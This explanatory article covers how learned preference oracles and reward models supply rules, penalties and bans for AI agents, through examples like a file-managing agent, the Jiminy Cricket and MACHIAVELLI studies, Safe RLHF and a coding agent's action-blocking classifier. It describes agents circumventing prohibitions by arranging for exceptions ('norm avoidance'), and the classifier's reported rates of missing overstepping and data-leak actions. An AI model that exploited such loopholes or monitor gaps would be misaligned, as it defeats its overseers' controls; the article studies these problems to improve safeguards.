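# Learned preference oracles as a source of rules for an AI agent

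## What a preference oracle is and how one is learned

A preference oracle judges descriptions of behaviour, either by scoring one or by picking the better of two. Developers of AI agents use these oracles when they cannot specify in advance everything an agent should and should not do. People are too slow and expensive to judge an agent's behaviour as it runs, so the oracle is usually a trained model. Its scores can serve as the agent's goal, as a basis for prohibitions, or as material for written rules.

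Suppose a software agent manages a small firm's shared drive, with instructions to free up space and to delete nothing that is in use. It finds a folder of family photographs that an employee left there three years ago and nobody has opened since. The instructions permit the agent either to delete the folder or to move it to cheap storage and write to its owner, but they don't rank these options. The agent sends descriptions of both to an oracle, which returns a score of 1 for deleting and 2 for archiving, so the agent archives the folder. The oracle lets the agent choose even though whoever wrote the instructions never thought of photographs.

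### The terms

An agent is a system that observes its situation and takes an action, which leads to a new situation. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. For example, before consulting anything, the file agent might have had a 60% chance of deleting and a 40% chance of archiving. A query is one question to an oracle about a behaviour or a pair of behaviours.

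The term "oracle" comes from learning theory, where it means any source that answers queries, however it works inside. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses it this way in describing an agent that has no reward signal of its own. The agent queries the oracle, and each answer gives it a hint about the reward. The survey allows for oracles that are noisy or unreliable. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom use the same word for a confined superintelligence that can only answer questions, and *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* weighs the precautions that might keep such a system under control. A preference oracle is a far more limited component that rates behaviour, and the usual worry is that its ratings are wrong.

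A learned oracle is a model trained to stand in for a reference oracle, the better judge against which developers test it, which may be people, hand-made labels or a larger model. Developers use the learned oracle to save time and money. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents that needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than any person could rate. They collected human judgements on less than 1% of the agents' interactions and used a learned oracle to score the rest. In parallel runs, they replaced the human raters with a program that always preferred the behaviour with the higher true reward in the task, which gave them an error-free reference to compare the humans with.

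In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the statistical method behind preference oracles, which ranks things from paired comparisons. Chess ratings rest on a similar idea. Kaufmann and colleagues date preference-based reinforcement learning to 2011, when two groups introduced it independently. Christiano and colleagues then scaled it up to deep neural networks and taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback. In 2021, the Allen Institute for AI put an oracle for ethics online. This language model, called Delphi, gave moral verdicts on situations that visitors typed in.

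### The kinds of learned oracle in use

The most common kind of preference oracle is the reward model, which gives each behaviour a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual construction. Developers add a small layer to a language model, which converts the model's final internal state into a score for a given prompt and candidate answer. Most reward models learn from comparisons between answers. When a program can check the answer, as in school mathematics, developers can instead label each solution correct or incorrect and train the model to predict the label (an outcome reward model), or label every step of the reasoning (a process reward model).

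A moral classifier learns from single cases. People label short descriptions of conduct, such as "I deleted a colleague's family photographs without asking", as acceptable or wrong, and the model learns to predict the label for new descriptions, often with a probability. Because the labels are absolute, the classifier has a boundary between acceptable and wrong from the start, set by the people who did the labelling. But the file agent issues commands to a disk, so something has to turn those commands into a sentence before the classifier can score them, and the score cannot reflect anything the sentence leaves out.

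Developers can also skip the training and simply instruct a general language model to judge. Lambert reproduces the prompt from MT-Bench, an early test of chat assistants. It instructs the model to compare two answers for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore their order and length, explain itself briefly, and finish with a verdict for one answer, the other, or a tie. Lambert finds that judges which write out their verdicts tend to trail reward models on benchmarks built to test judging. The gap is small in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), which lists averages over four such benchmarks, taken from DeepSeek's reproductions, of 67.8 for a prompted judge, 68.6 for a standard reward model and 69.9 for a judge with special training. The number of queries may matter more than the difference in scores. A judge that only takes pairs needs 120 queries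 to compare 16 candidate actions with one another, while a reward model needs 16 to score them.

The fourth kind is a judge that scores against a checklist, or rubric. A person or another language model writes a list of criteria for the task, the judge marks each one as met or not, and a program adds up the marks, often with weights. Lambert classes rubrics as AI feedback specific to each prompt. For the photographs, the criteria might cover whether the data remain recoverable, whether the owner has had notice, and how much space the action frees. Unlike bare scores of 2 and 1, the marks let a reader see why one action outscored another. But someone has to choose the criteria and weights, which is part of the rule-writing that the oracle was meant to avoid.

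### From comparisons to scores

Training a reward model starts with collecting comparisons. Some projects also record marks out of five, but Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book that almost everyone trains on pairs. His example is two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither is the correct answer, and most people would struggle to write a better one, but they can choose between them.

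Christiano and colleagues showed raters two video clips, each one to two seconds long. The rater picked one, called them equally good, or said they couldn't be compared, in which case the pair was left out of the database. A typical comparison took three to five seconds, and each experiment with human feedback used between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. With language models, developers usually sample several answers to one prompt. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Each answer appears in several of those pairs, and Lambert reports that mixing the pairs into the dataset as if they were independent made the model overfit, so OpenAI's team kept each prompt's pairs together and averaged them.

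Next comes an assumption about how the raters choose. In the Bradley–Terry model every behaviour has a hidden strength, a positive number, and the chance that a rater prefers a to b is a's strength divided by the sum of the two. If r is the logarithm of the strength, this becomes

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The oracle scores archiving the photographs at 2 and deleting them at 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. The model predicts that about three in four raters would archive them. With equal scores it predicts an even split, and with a difference of 2 it predicts that 88% would choose the higher-scoring option.

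The formula predicts that people err often on close calls and almost never on obvious ones. Christiano and colleagues thought the second prediction too generous, since a tired rater can press the wrong key even on the easiest pair. So they assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which would lower the 73% to 71% and cap all predictions at 95%.

The last step is to find the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing r so that the raters' actual choices are as probable as possible. For each comparison, the training program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the current model gave to the rater's choice, and adjusts the network to reduce it. If the model gave archiving a probability of 0.73, the loss is 0.31 when the rater archived and 1.31 when the rater deleted. The adjustment raises the score of the chosen behaviour and lowers that of the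 rejected one, and it is larger when the model gave the choice a lower probability. If 100 people compared these two actions and 73 chose to archive, the best-fitting difference between the scores would be almost exactly 1.

A network computes every behaviour's score with the same parameters rather than storing a separate score for each, so it can score an action that no rater ever saw. This makes the oracle useful to an agent, but it is also why the scores can be wrong in ways that the training comparisons do not reveal.

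Sometimes no set of scores fits the raters' choices. Suppose raters choose a over b 73% of the time and b over c 73% of the time. Each difference in score must then be 1, so the difference between a and c must be 2, and raters should choose a over c 88% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, no set of scores reproduces all three figures. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general condition for scores to fit. If each preference frequency is converted into log-odds, the sum around any closed loop of comparisons must be zero. People who prefer a to b, b to c and c to a violate this condition. The fitting procedure still returns scores, as a compromise. The classical theorem that lets a single number represent a person's preferences requires them to be consistent in several ways. Lambert argues in his lecture that essentially none of these requirements is met in this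 kind of training, because preferences drift, depend on framing, and combine many considerations into one figure.

A reward model can fit the data well and still learn the wrong preferences. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* considers raters who do not always weigh the options and sometimes fall back on a habit, such as favouring the familiar format or the more concise answer. If that habit can be expressed as a score for each option, the Bradley–Terry model fits the data perfectly but includes the habit in the reward. The reward then ranks a pair wrongly whenever the habit outweighs the real difference between the options. For example, raters who skim might prefer the file agent's plan to delete because it is shorter.

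### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding 10 to both scores in the example gives archiving 12 and deleting 11, but the difference is still 1 and the prediction is still 73%. No number of further comparisons could distinguish the two sets of scores, because the formula uses only the difference. Doubling the scores would change the prediction to 88%, because the difference would become 2. The scale therefore has a unit but no natural zero. Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to average zero, which is only a convention.

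For language models, comparisons leave even more of the score undetermined. Raters nearly always compare answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt then changes none of the predicted preferences, so each prompt has its own arbitrary zero. The constants in a trained network depend on its architecture and on incidental details of training, and the comparisons do not correct them.

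This doesn't matter to an agent that only wants the best action on a menu, since adding 10 to every score leaves the same action on top, but it does matter to anyone who wants to separate permitted actions from forbidden ones. Suppose the file agent must also choose between emailing the firm's client list to an outside contractor and posting it on a public website. The oracle may well score emailing, the less bad option, at 2 and posting at 1, the same scores it gave to archiving and deleting the photographs. A rule that forbids everything below 1.5 would then stop the agent from deleting some old pictures but let it email the client list to the contractor. This could happen even if every comparison were correct, because the comparisons only record that archiving is better than deleting and emailing is better than posting, not whether any of the four actions is acceptable.

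*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) correctly notes that a single reward model score has no meaning as a probability, and that a developer who wants to use scores as a safety gate must add a step that converts them into probabilities. The literature is not always careful about this. Lambert writes at one point that a reward model outputs the probability that an input is "of high quality", though his own derivation yields only the probability that one input beats another.

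That step needs judgements about single behaviours, not pairs. One way to get them, proposed by Rho and Lee (2025) in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, is to add a "reject all" option to each comparison and fix its score at zero. The score of any other answer is then the log-odds that a rater would choose it over rejecting everything, so a positive score means that raters would accept the answer more often than not. The standard for acceptance can differ between prompts, as it should, since people tolerate less in a factual answer than in a poem. In their experiments, a system that used the zero threshold to withhold substandard answers returned 70% fewer of them than one that always returned its top-scoring candidate.

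*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* anchors the scale with labels instead. Some answers in its training pairs are labeled good, normal or bad, and the model is trained to score each labeled answer within the matching part of the scale. Ranking accuracy barely changed, with the benchmark average moving by between −0.3 and +0.7 points across four model sizes. Those benchmarks mostly reward picking the better answer, so they are a weak test of whether the line between good and bad falls in the right place.

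Resampling the data can also easily invalidate a zero obtained in this way. Suppose raters see one answer at a time and reject 10% of them. If an engineer balances the data by resampling it until half the cases are rejections, every score falls by about 2.2, according to Rho and Lee's correction. An answer that raters would accept 88% of the time should score 2, but it now scores −0.2 and counts as forbidden, even though the ranking of the answers has not changed.

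## Using scores as objectives, penalties and prohibitions

A developer who has an oracle must still decide how its scores should affect the agent's actions. The agent can treat the score as its goal, subtract it from the task's value, or refuse any action whose score crosses a set threshold. The same oracle, with the same errors, can lead to a different action in each case.

### Objectives, penalties and threshold rules

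Let f(a) be the oracle's probability that action a is wrong, and V(a) the value of a for the agent's task. If the score is the agent's objective, the agent ignores V(a) and takes the action with the lowest f(a). With a penalty, it takes the action with the highest total of

V(a) − w · f(a)

where w is a weight that the designer sets. Under a threshold rule, it takes the action with the highest V(a) among those for which f(a) is no more than τ, a limit that the designer also sets.

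Suppose the agent has three actions to choose from.

| Action | Task value | Probability of being wrong | Total at weight 5 | Total at weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.6 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 7 | 0.3 | 5.5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 0.05 | 3.75 | 3 |

With the score as its objective, the agent takes C. With a penalty weight of 5 it takes A, and with a weight of 20 it takes C. A ban on scores above 0.5 rules out A, so the agent takes B, while a ban on scores above 0.2 leaves only C. The penalty favours B only if the weight is between 10 and 12, so a designer who wants that compromise must choose the weight from a narrow range. The oracle's three probabilities are the same in every case, so the designer's weight or threshold is part of the rule.

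With a weight of 20, an action that is certain to be wrong loses 20 points, but a valuable enough task can outweigh that penalty. If A were worth 30 instead of 10, its total would be 18 and the agent would take it, although the ban on scores above 0.5 would still stop it.

Small errors in the score also have different effects in each case. When the score is the objective, an error changes the choice only if it is larger than the gap between the two best scores. A penalty multiplies the error by the weight. At weight 5, A leads B by 1.5 points, so the agent switches only if the oracle is wrong by 0.3 about one of them. At weight 11, B leads C by only 0.25 points, so an error of 0.03 is enough. A threshold rule ignores errors that don't cross the threshold, so A is forbidden whether it scores 0.6 or 0.9. But if A's score falls from 0.51 to 0.49, A goes from forbidden to the agent's first choice.

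The three uses also place different requirements on the oracle's scale. An ordinary reward model's scores have no natural zero. They can still serve as an objective for a single choice, or as a penalty if someone tunes the weight to their scale, but they cannot serve as a prohibition until someone has fixed the zero.

### The Jiminy Cricket experiments

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues compared penalties with bans in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021). They used 25 text adventures from the 1980s games company Infocom, in which the player types commands and reads what happens. Annotators spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of source code, marking every place where the player does something good or bad and grading it from 1 to 3. Trespassing is a 1, theft a 2 and killing a person a 3. The games' own points were a poor moral guide. One game awards three points for squeezing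 a lizard to death, and the annotators had labelled 17.2% of the rewarded actions in expert players' walkthroughs as immoral.

In the agent they tested, one language model proposed commands and a second network estimated how much future reward each would bring, a figure known as the Q-value. The learned oracle was RoBERTa-large, a language model trained on short everyday moral scenarios. It saw each command only as a sentence of the form "I [action]." and knew nothing about the scene. The agent then chose by the adjusted value

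Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ]

where c is the situation and the bracketed term equals 1 if the oracle's score f(a) is above the threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. The researchers set γ to 10, which they considered large enough to act as a ban. Strictly speaking it is a fixed penalty. If every available command is above the threshold, each loses 10 points and the agent's ranking of them stays the same.

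The researchers set τ at 0.39, the value at which the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless commands proposed along the expert walkthroughs. They found that value using the games' hand-made labels, which they otherwise used only for evaluation, so the test was not entirely independent of the oracle's setup.

The results below are averages over all 25 games. The immorality figure is the sum of the grades for everything bad the agent did to others in one episode of at most 100 actions.

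| Source of judgements and use | Immorality per episode | Game completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier, ban above threshold | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Classifier, raw score as penalty | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Classifier, penalty on game reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Hand-made labels, penalty on game reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Hand-made labels, ban | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The classifier's ban cut average immorality by 39%, with improvement in 22 of the 25 games. The paper's text gives 64% and 23 games, but its tables don't support those figures. *Starcross* and *Moonmist* account for just over half of the total drop. In the other 23 games, immorality fell by about a quarter.

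With hand-made labels, the same ban almost eliminated immoral actions, so most of those that remained under the learned oracle were due to the classifier's mistakes. The classifier answered 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions correctly. Given one immoral and one harmless command from the games, it scored the immoral one higher 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of these errors must come from a lack of context, since "I take watch." is the same sentence whether the watch belongs to the player or to a murdered man.

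The raw score did worse than the threshold on both measures. With γ at 10, a difference of 0.1 between the scores of two harmless commands changes the gap between their Q-values by 1, so noise in the classifier can change which command ranks higher. The threshold removes this noise by treating all low scores alike. However, the researchers kept γ at 10 throughout, so they did not show that a threshold beats a raw score with a well-chosen weight.

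A similar doubt applies to the penalty on reward, which took half a point from the game's reward after each flagged action. Even with perfect labels, this left immorality at 1.26. But half a point is small beside the three points for killing the lizard, while the ban acts as a large penalty, so the two methods differ in size as well as in kind. The ban also applies from the first step, whereas an agent learns about a penalty on reward by taking the bad action and losing points. Throughout training, the agent with the ban took fewer immoral actions than the agent with no oracle. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the penalty on reward has the advantage of taking into account consequences that appear only after the action.

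When the researchers replaced the classifier with a model trained to predict how pleasant a situation is, total immorality rose to 2.44, but actions in the most severe category fell from 0.054 to 0.040 per episode. An oracle that prevents more harm overall may therefore prevent less of the most severe harm, because a ban with one threshold treats trespassing and murder alike.

The bans reduced progress only slightly, but none of these agents completed even 4% of the average game. Bans might hinder agents much more later in the games. The experts who finished the games accumulated an immorality of 14.12, and the labels mark any action with something bad about it, even if a good reason outweighs the harm. If a player breaks a window to rescue someone, the damage still counts, so a ban would forbid breaking the window whatever the reason.

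### Several scores, and weights between them

A single score doesn't reveal why an action is wrong. Sagar, in *Patronus*, a project at TU Delft, replaced it with five, taken from a psychological theory that divides moral intuition into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A language model labelled the morally charged moments in five of the Jiminy Cricket games on each dimension, and the agent subtracted

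γ · Σ wᵢ (viceᵢ − virtueᵢ)

from its Q-values, again with γ at 10. Because virtues lower the penalty, good marks can pay for bad ones. With equal weights, an action that is both harmful and loyal receives no penalty.

The agent with equal weights completed 6.29% of the games and collected 0.03 vices per percent completed. Without moral shaping the figures were 6.55% and 0.09, and with the 2021 classifier's ban they were 5.00% and 0.10. This comparison gives the new method an advantage, because its agent chose actions using the same labels that later measured its conduct, while the 2021 classifier had only the sentence. The labels were also unreliable. Sagar checked 150, agreed completely with 70.7% and found 19.3% entirely wrong. In the game *Enchanter*, the labelling model had marked the game's warnings about dangerous places as acts of care by the player, so agents earned moral credit for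 trying to walk into danger. Excluding that game almost eliminated the gain in virtue, though vices remained well below those of the other agents.

Sagar also took weights from a survey of American liberals, moderates and conservatives. The liberal agent gave more weight to care than the conservative one and did slightly less harm, 0.79 against 0.88. But the moderate agent cheated less than the other two, although its weight on fairness was between theirs. Changing the weights by this much does not reliably produce the behaviour the designer intended.

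Weights also determine what the agent does when it cannot obey every rule. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) gave a simulated cleaning robot four norms and let it suspend any of them for a penalty per time step. Keeping the rooms clean had a weight of 1, not talking over people 5, avoiding damage to itself 200, and not letting people come to harm 40,000. The robot looks for the policy that obeys as many of the important norms as possible for as long as possible. It can therefore still act when strict prohibitions would rule out every available action, but only because the designers had already decided that one step of risking injury is as bad as 200 steps of risking damage to the robot.

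Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, made the weight adjustable after training. They worked with MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games with labels for deception, killing, power-seeking and other conduct, and tested on ten of the games. Their agent chose actions with probability

π(a) = (1 − α) · P_task(a) + α · P_oracle(a)

where P_task comes from an agent trained only to score points and P_oracle from classifiers that read the scene as well as the action. The classifiers were right 88.8% of the time on average. This formula bans nothing unless α is 1. At an α of 0.5, an action that the oracle rates at zero still keeps half of its original probability.

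On a scale where an agent choosing at random commits 100 violations, the agent trained to score points committed 162. Setting α to 0.5 reduced this to about 100, but the game score fell from 29.7 to 15.6. With α at 1, the agent committed 95 violations and scored no more points than the random agent. An older agent, trained with a threshold penalty like Jiminy Cricket's, committed 106 violations and still scored 27.7, which looks like a better tradeoff. The method with adjustable α works better when it has one target. When steered away only from killing, its agent killed about half as often as the random agent, while the older agent killed about as often as the random one. The same study also had a small language model, LLaMA 2 7B, play the games, and adding an ethical instruction to its prompt lowered its violations only from 104 to 97.

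### Limiting the average cost

Designers often find it easier to state how much harm they would tolerate than to set a penalty for it. They can then give the agent a constraint, so that it maximises expected task value while keeping expected harm within a limit d. If harm is measured as the probability of being wrong and the limit is 0.2, the best policy for the three actions above takes B 60% of the time and C 40%, for an average value of 5.8. With a limit of 0.5, the best policy takes A two times out of three and B otherwise, whereas a threshold rule at 0.5 would forbid A altogether.

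The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the constraint back into a penalty and learn its weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, during training. The multiplier rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. For the limit of 0.2 it settles at 12, where B and C have the same total, so the agent can mix them freely. For the limit of 0.5 it settles at 10, where A and B tie.

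In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this to the language model Alpaca-7B. They trained a reward model on judgements of which answer was more helpful and a separate cost model on judgements of which was more harmful. Raters also labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and an answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. These labels give the cost scale a zero point, which comparisons alone do not. Training treats the boundary between safe and unsafe as an imaginary answer with a cost of zero, and pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

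Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers to the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the answers more helpful. These gains can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round also brought new training data, and the later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful answers. A comparison with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100 is a better test of the multiplier. Weights of 0.5 and below put too little emphasis on safety, and weights of 5 and above put too little on helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 gave better results, but the adjustable multiplier still outperformed them, at least according to GPT-4, which judged these answers.

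Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead. But nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 5 average −0.4, which satisfies the limit even though one answer in ten is seriously harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) makes the distinction explicit by calling an answer safe only if its own cost is at most zero. Later methods, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reviews, require the limit to hold with high confidence or constrain the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. That paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model writes its answer.

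### Blocking the actions of a coding agent

An agent with a good average score can still delete the wrong database, so developers of agents that work on real files have turned to a ban that applies to each action. By default, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code used to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users who are constantly asked for approval stop paying attention to what they approve. Auto mode instead sends each action to a classifier, which blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced in August 2026 that the mode had become the default on several plans, and reported that after a block the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user.

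The Decoder's *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed* reports that the classifier isn't given the agent's tool results, so that malicious text in a file or web page cannot manipulate it. Like the Jiminy Cricket classifier, it therefore classifies some actions without context that might change the classification, though here the omission is deliberate.

The website gu-log (2026) reproduces Anthropic's test figures, which show the trade-off between a stricter and a looser ban. The first stage of the classifier wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions, and the full system only 0.4%. But the full system also let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, compared with 6.6% for the first stage. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, it let through 5.7%, compared with 1.8%. With only 52 real cases, the true rate behind the 17%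 could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Even 9% would be poor for a system that was the only safeguard, and Anthropic still recommends running the agent in an isolated environment.

### Arranging for a rule not to apply

An agent can also get around a prohibition without exploiting any error in the oracle. Suppose the file agent may not delete a folder that anyone has opened in the past month. It could move the folder to a place where nobody will look, wait a month and then delete it. An oracle that scores one command at a time may correctly find nothing wrong with moving a folder or with deleting one that nobody uses. Neither a lower threshold nor a more accurate score for each command would prevent this.

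In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) calls this norm avoidance. In one example, a version of Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, except in self-defence when next to an orange one. Since eating ghosts earns points, the agent does best by seeking out orange ghosts. In another, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when late, so it waits at the stop to collect more passengers and then speeds. Alcaraz's example of similar behaviour in people is those who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns partly because dog owners were allowed outside.

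His definition depends on who caused the exception and whether the agent had another way to reach its goal. If an obstacle blocks the road, a self-driving car may use the pavement, unless it could take a longer route without breaking the rules. An agent that triggered the exception itself may benefit from it only if it had to do so to reach another legitimate goal. To apply this, the agent learns separate estimates of how likely each action is to break a rule, to disable one, or to lead to conduct that a disabled rule would have forbidden. The agent counts as responsible for disabling a rule if another available action was less likely to disable it.

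The agent then ranks its options in strict order instead of adding up weighted penalties. It first minimises outright violations, then conduct that would break rules it has itself disabled, and considers reward only among the actions that remain, so no amount of reward can outweigh a violation. Alcaraz tried this on six small cases covering the combinations his definition allows. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one. The simplest strict ordering got four right, a version that also preferred compliant routes got five, and one that allowed for legitimate second goals got all six.

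The last two versions differ on a case in which a household uses less than its share of energy to help its neighbours, which also happens to entitle it to buy cheap power for storage. Alcaraz thinks the household should be free to buy the power, but concedes that others may disagree. The six cases are far simpler than anything a deployed agent would meet, because the outcome of every action is certain and the designer has already labelled the rules, exceptions and goals. A learned oracle that returns one score per action doesn't supply those labels, so using this method with such an oracle would first require written rules that state their exceptions.

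## Recovering written rules from an oracle's judgements

The file agent can learn from a score that archiving a folder is better than deleting it, but not why. If it deletes an employee's photographs, the firm can show her only a number, with no reasoning she could challenge. If the firm instead had a written rule, "delete nothing until its owner has had a month to object", she could point out that she was on leave that month, and the firm could amend the rule. An agent can also use a written rule to plan, working out which sequences of actions the rule permits before it takes the first step, without sending every step to the oracle.

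A written rule's fidelity is the share of unseen cases on which it gives the same verdict as the oracle. The cases must be unseen because a list of the training cases and their verdicts would match the oracle on every one of them. Fidelity also needs a baseline, because if the oracle forbids one action in ten, a rule that permits everything has a fidelity of 90%.

A rule with high fidelity to an oracle may still be wrong, because fidelity measures only how often the two agree. Suppose an oracle answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a rule matches its answers 90% of the time. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The rule is therefore right 90% of the time if they disagree only where the oracle is wrong, and 70% of the time if they disagree only where the oracle is right.

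### Rules from judged cases

The oldest method is inductive logic programming, in which a program searches for a logical rule that covers every positive example and no negative one. In the 2000s, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson applied it to the ethical dilemma of whether a health worker should accept a competent adult's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. They took the correct answers from a book on medical decision-making and assumed that ethicists agree on them.

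Three numbers between −2 and 2 describe how far each action respects the patient's autonomy, avoids harm and does good. Suppose a patient refuses an injection out of an irrational fear of needles and will come to some harm without it. Trying again might score −1 for autonomy and 1 for avoiding harm, and accepting the refusal might score 1 and −1. The program subtracts the second action's scores from the first's, which gives differences of −2 for autonomy and 2 for avoiding harm. A rule is a set of clauses, each of which states the minimum differences at which the first action takes precedence over the second. The program starts with the rule that every action takes precedence over every other, then adds and tightens conditions until the rule prefers the right action in every training case and never the wrong one.

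The dilemma has 18 possible cases in this scheme. After training on four of them, the program had learned a rule that gave the ethicists' answer in the other 14. The rule is that the health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if the decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting the refusal would mean either any harm or a severe loss of benefit. The Andersons believed nobody had stated this principle before.

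A fidelity of 14 out of 14 is less impressive than it looks, because people had already decided which three duties matter and graded each action on them. Someone has to recognise that a fear is irrational, or that harm will follow, before the rule can be applied. The rule was still usable, and the Andersons built it into EthEl, a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how many hours that would take, and EthEl calculates when to remind the patient again and when to notify the doctor. *GENETH*, a more general analyser of ethical dilemmas, also lets users trace each clause of a principle back to the cases that produced it, so someone who disputes a decision can examine those cases.

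A developer can turn an oracle's ratings into rules by setting cut-offs on the rating scale. Serramia, Seymour and colleagues (2023) did this for smart speakers in *Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms*, with preferences running from −1 (total disapproval) to 1 (total approval). With cut-offs at −0.25 and 0.25, for example, sharing that the user rates below −0.25 is prohibited and sharing rated above 0.25 is permitted. Ratings in between produce no rule, so the device has to ask the user. The cut-offs work like the threshold rules described earlier, except that they produce a list of rules the user can read before the device acts.

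Few users will answer hundreds of questions about their privacy, so Serramia and colleagues used a learned oracle to predict the missing answers. For each one, the oracle averages the answers of people who responded similarly to other questions. They tested it on a survey in which 1,737 people had each answered about 170 of 825 questions. On a five-point scale, its predictions of 12,007 hidden answers were off by an average of 0.60 points, compared with 1.04 for the average opinion of all participants and 1.61 for random guesses. On the scale from −1 to 1, that error is about 0.3, more than the distance between a neutral preference and a prohibition in the example above. Most predictions were much closer than this, but a minority of large errors raised the average, and these could produce rules that the user would reject.

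In a follow-up study, 47 people rated rules inferred for them alongside randomly generated ones. The inferred rules closed 24% of the gap between the random rules' average rating and a perfect rating. This is a modest gain, especially since the researchers skipped every preference that was too close to neutral to yield a rule. But they argue that even people's true preferences probably would not get perfect ratings.

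Serramia and colleagues also proposed cut-offs that depend on the confidence c of the prediction, with a prohibition below −1 + c/3 and a permission above 1 − 2c/3. At full confidence, these are −0.67 and 0.33, so a user who rates a practice at 0.5 gets a permission, while one who rates it at −0.5 gets no prohibition. The cut-offs favour sharing, although the device must still ask the second user.

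### Principles proposed by a language model

Both methods need someone to list the relevant duties or actions in advance, but a language model can propose its own terms. In a training method called Constitutional AI, a model judges answers by a written list of principles, or constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from judgements and looks for a constitution that would reproduce them.

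First, a language model receives two answers and which one the judge preferred, and suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite answer. Once it has done this for every pair, the program groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to each pair, and either votes for one answer or marks the principle as irrelevant. The program discards principles that don't help reproduce the judgements and those that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few.

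To measure fidelity, the researchers gave the finished list to a language model and had it judge new pairs. This test can mislead because the model already shares most people's preferences and would often agree with them without any list. On AlpacaEval, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, the list made almost no difference. The researchers therefore reversed all the labels and repeated the experiment. On 324 unseen pairs, the model matched 34% of the reversed labels without a list and 61% with one, so the list carried information about the judgements. But the model would have matched about 66% if it had simply reversed its usual verdicts.

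Checking the principles against other judgements was the most important step. Without it, the lists did no better than chance on reversed labels, so a language model's explanation of a single judgement is worth little until someone has tested it on others.

The result also depends on which model reads the list. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same lists that had helped GPT-4o, did no better than chance on the reversed labels, while the performance of Claude models dropped less. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) reports that models can find different principles in the same data and interpret the same principles differently. A developer who gives an existing list to a new agent therefore has to measure the list's fidelity again.

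Some of the principles were ones nobody would want an agent to follow. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes by chatbot users, the principle of choosing the "overly lengthy" answer applied to nearly all the votes and matched 57% of those. Findeis and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the voters used the principle. Even so, a developer who finds it in the list can delete it, which is much harder to do with a preference learned by a reward model.

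### Rubrics learned from comparisons

More recent work uses comparisons to produce rubrics, the checklists that a judge marks item by item. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) have a language model write criteria for one pair of answers and check whether a judge using them picks the preferred answer. If the judge doesn't, the model revises the criteria, up to ten times. The method then collects the criteria from many pairs, selects those that differ most from one another, and stops when new ones mostly repeat what it already has. It stopped after 70 pairs with about 60 criteria, which it then arranged under five headings.

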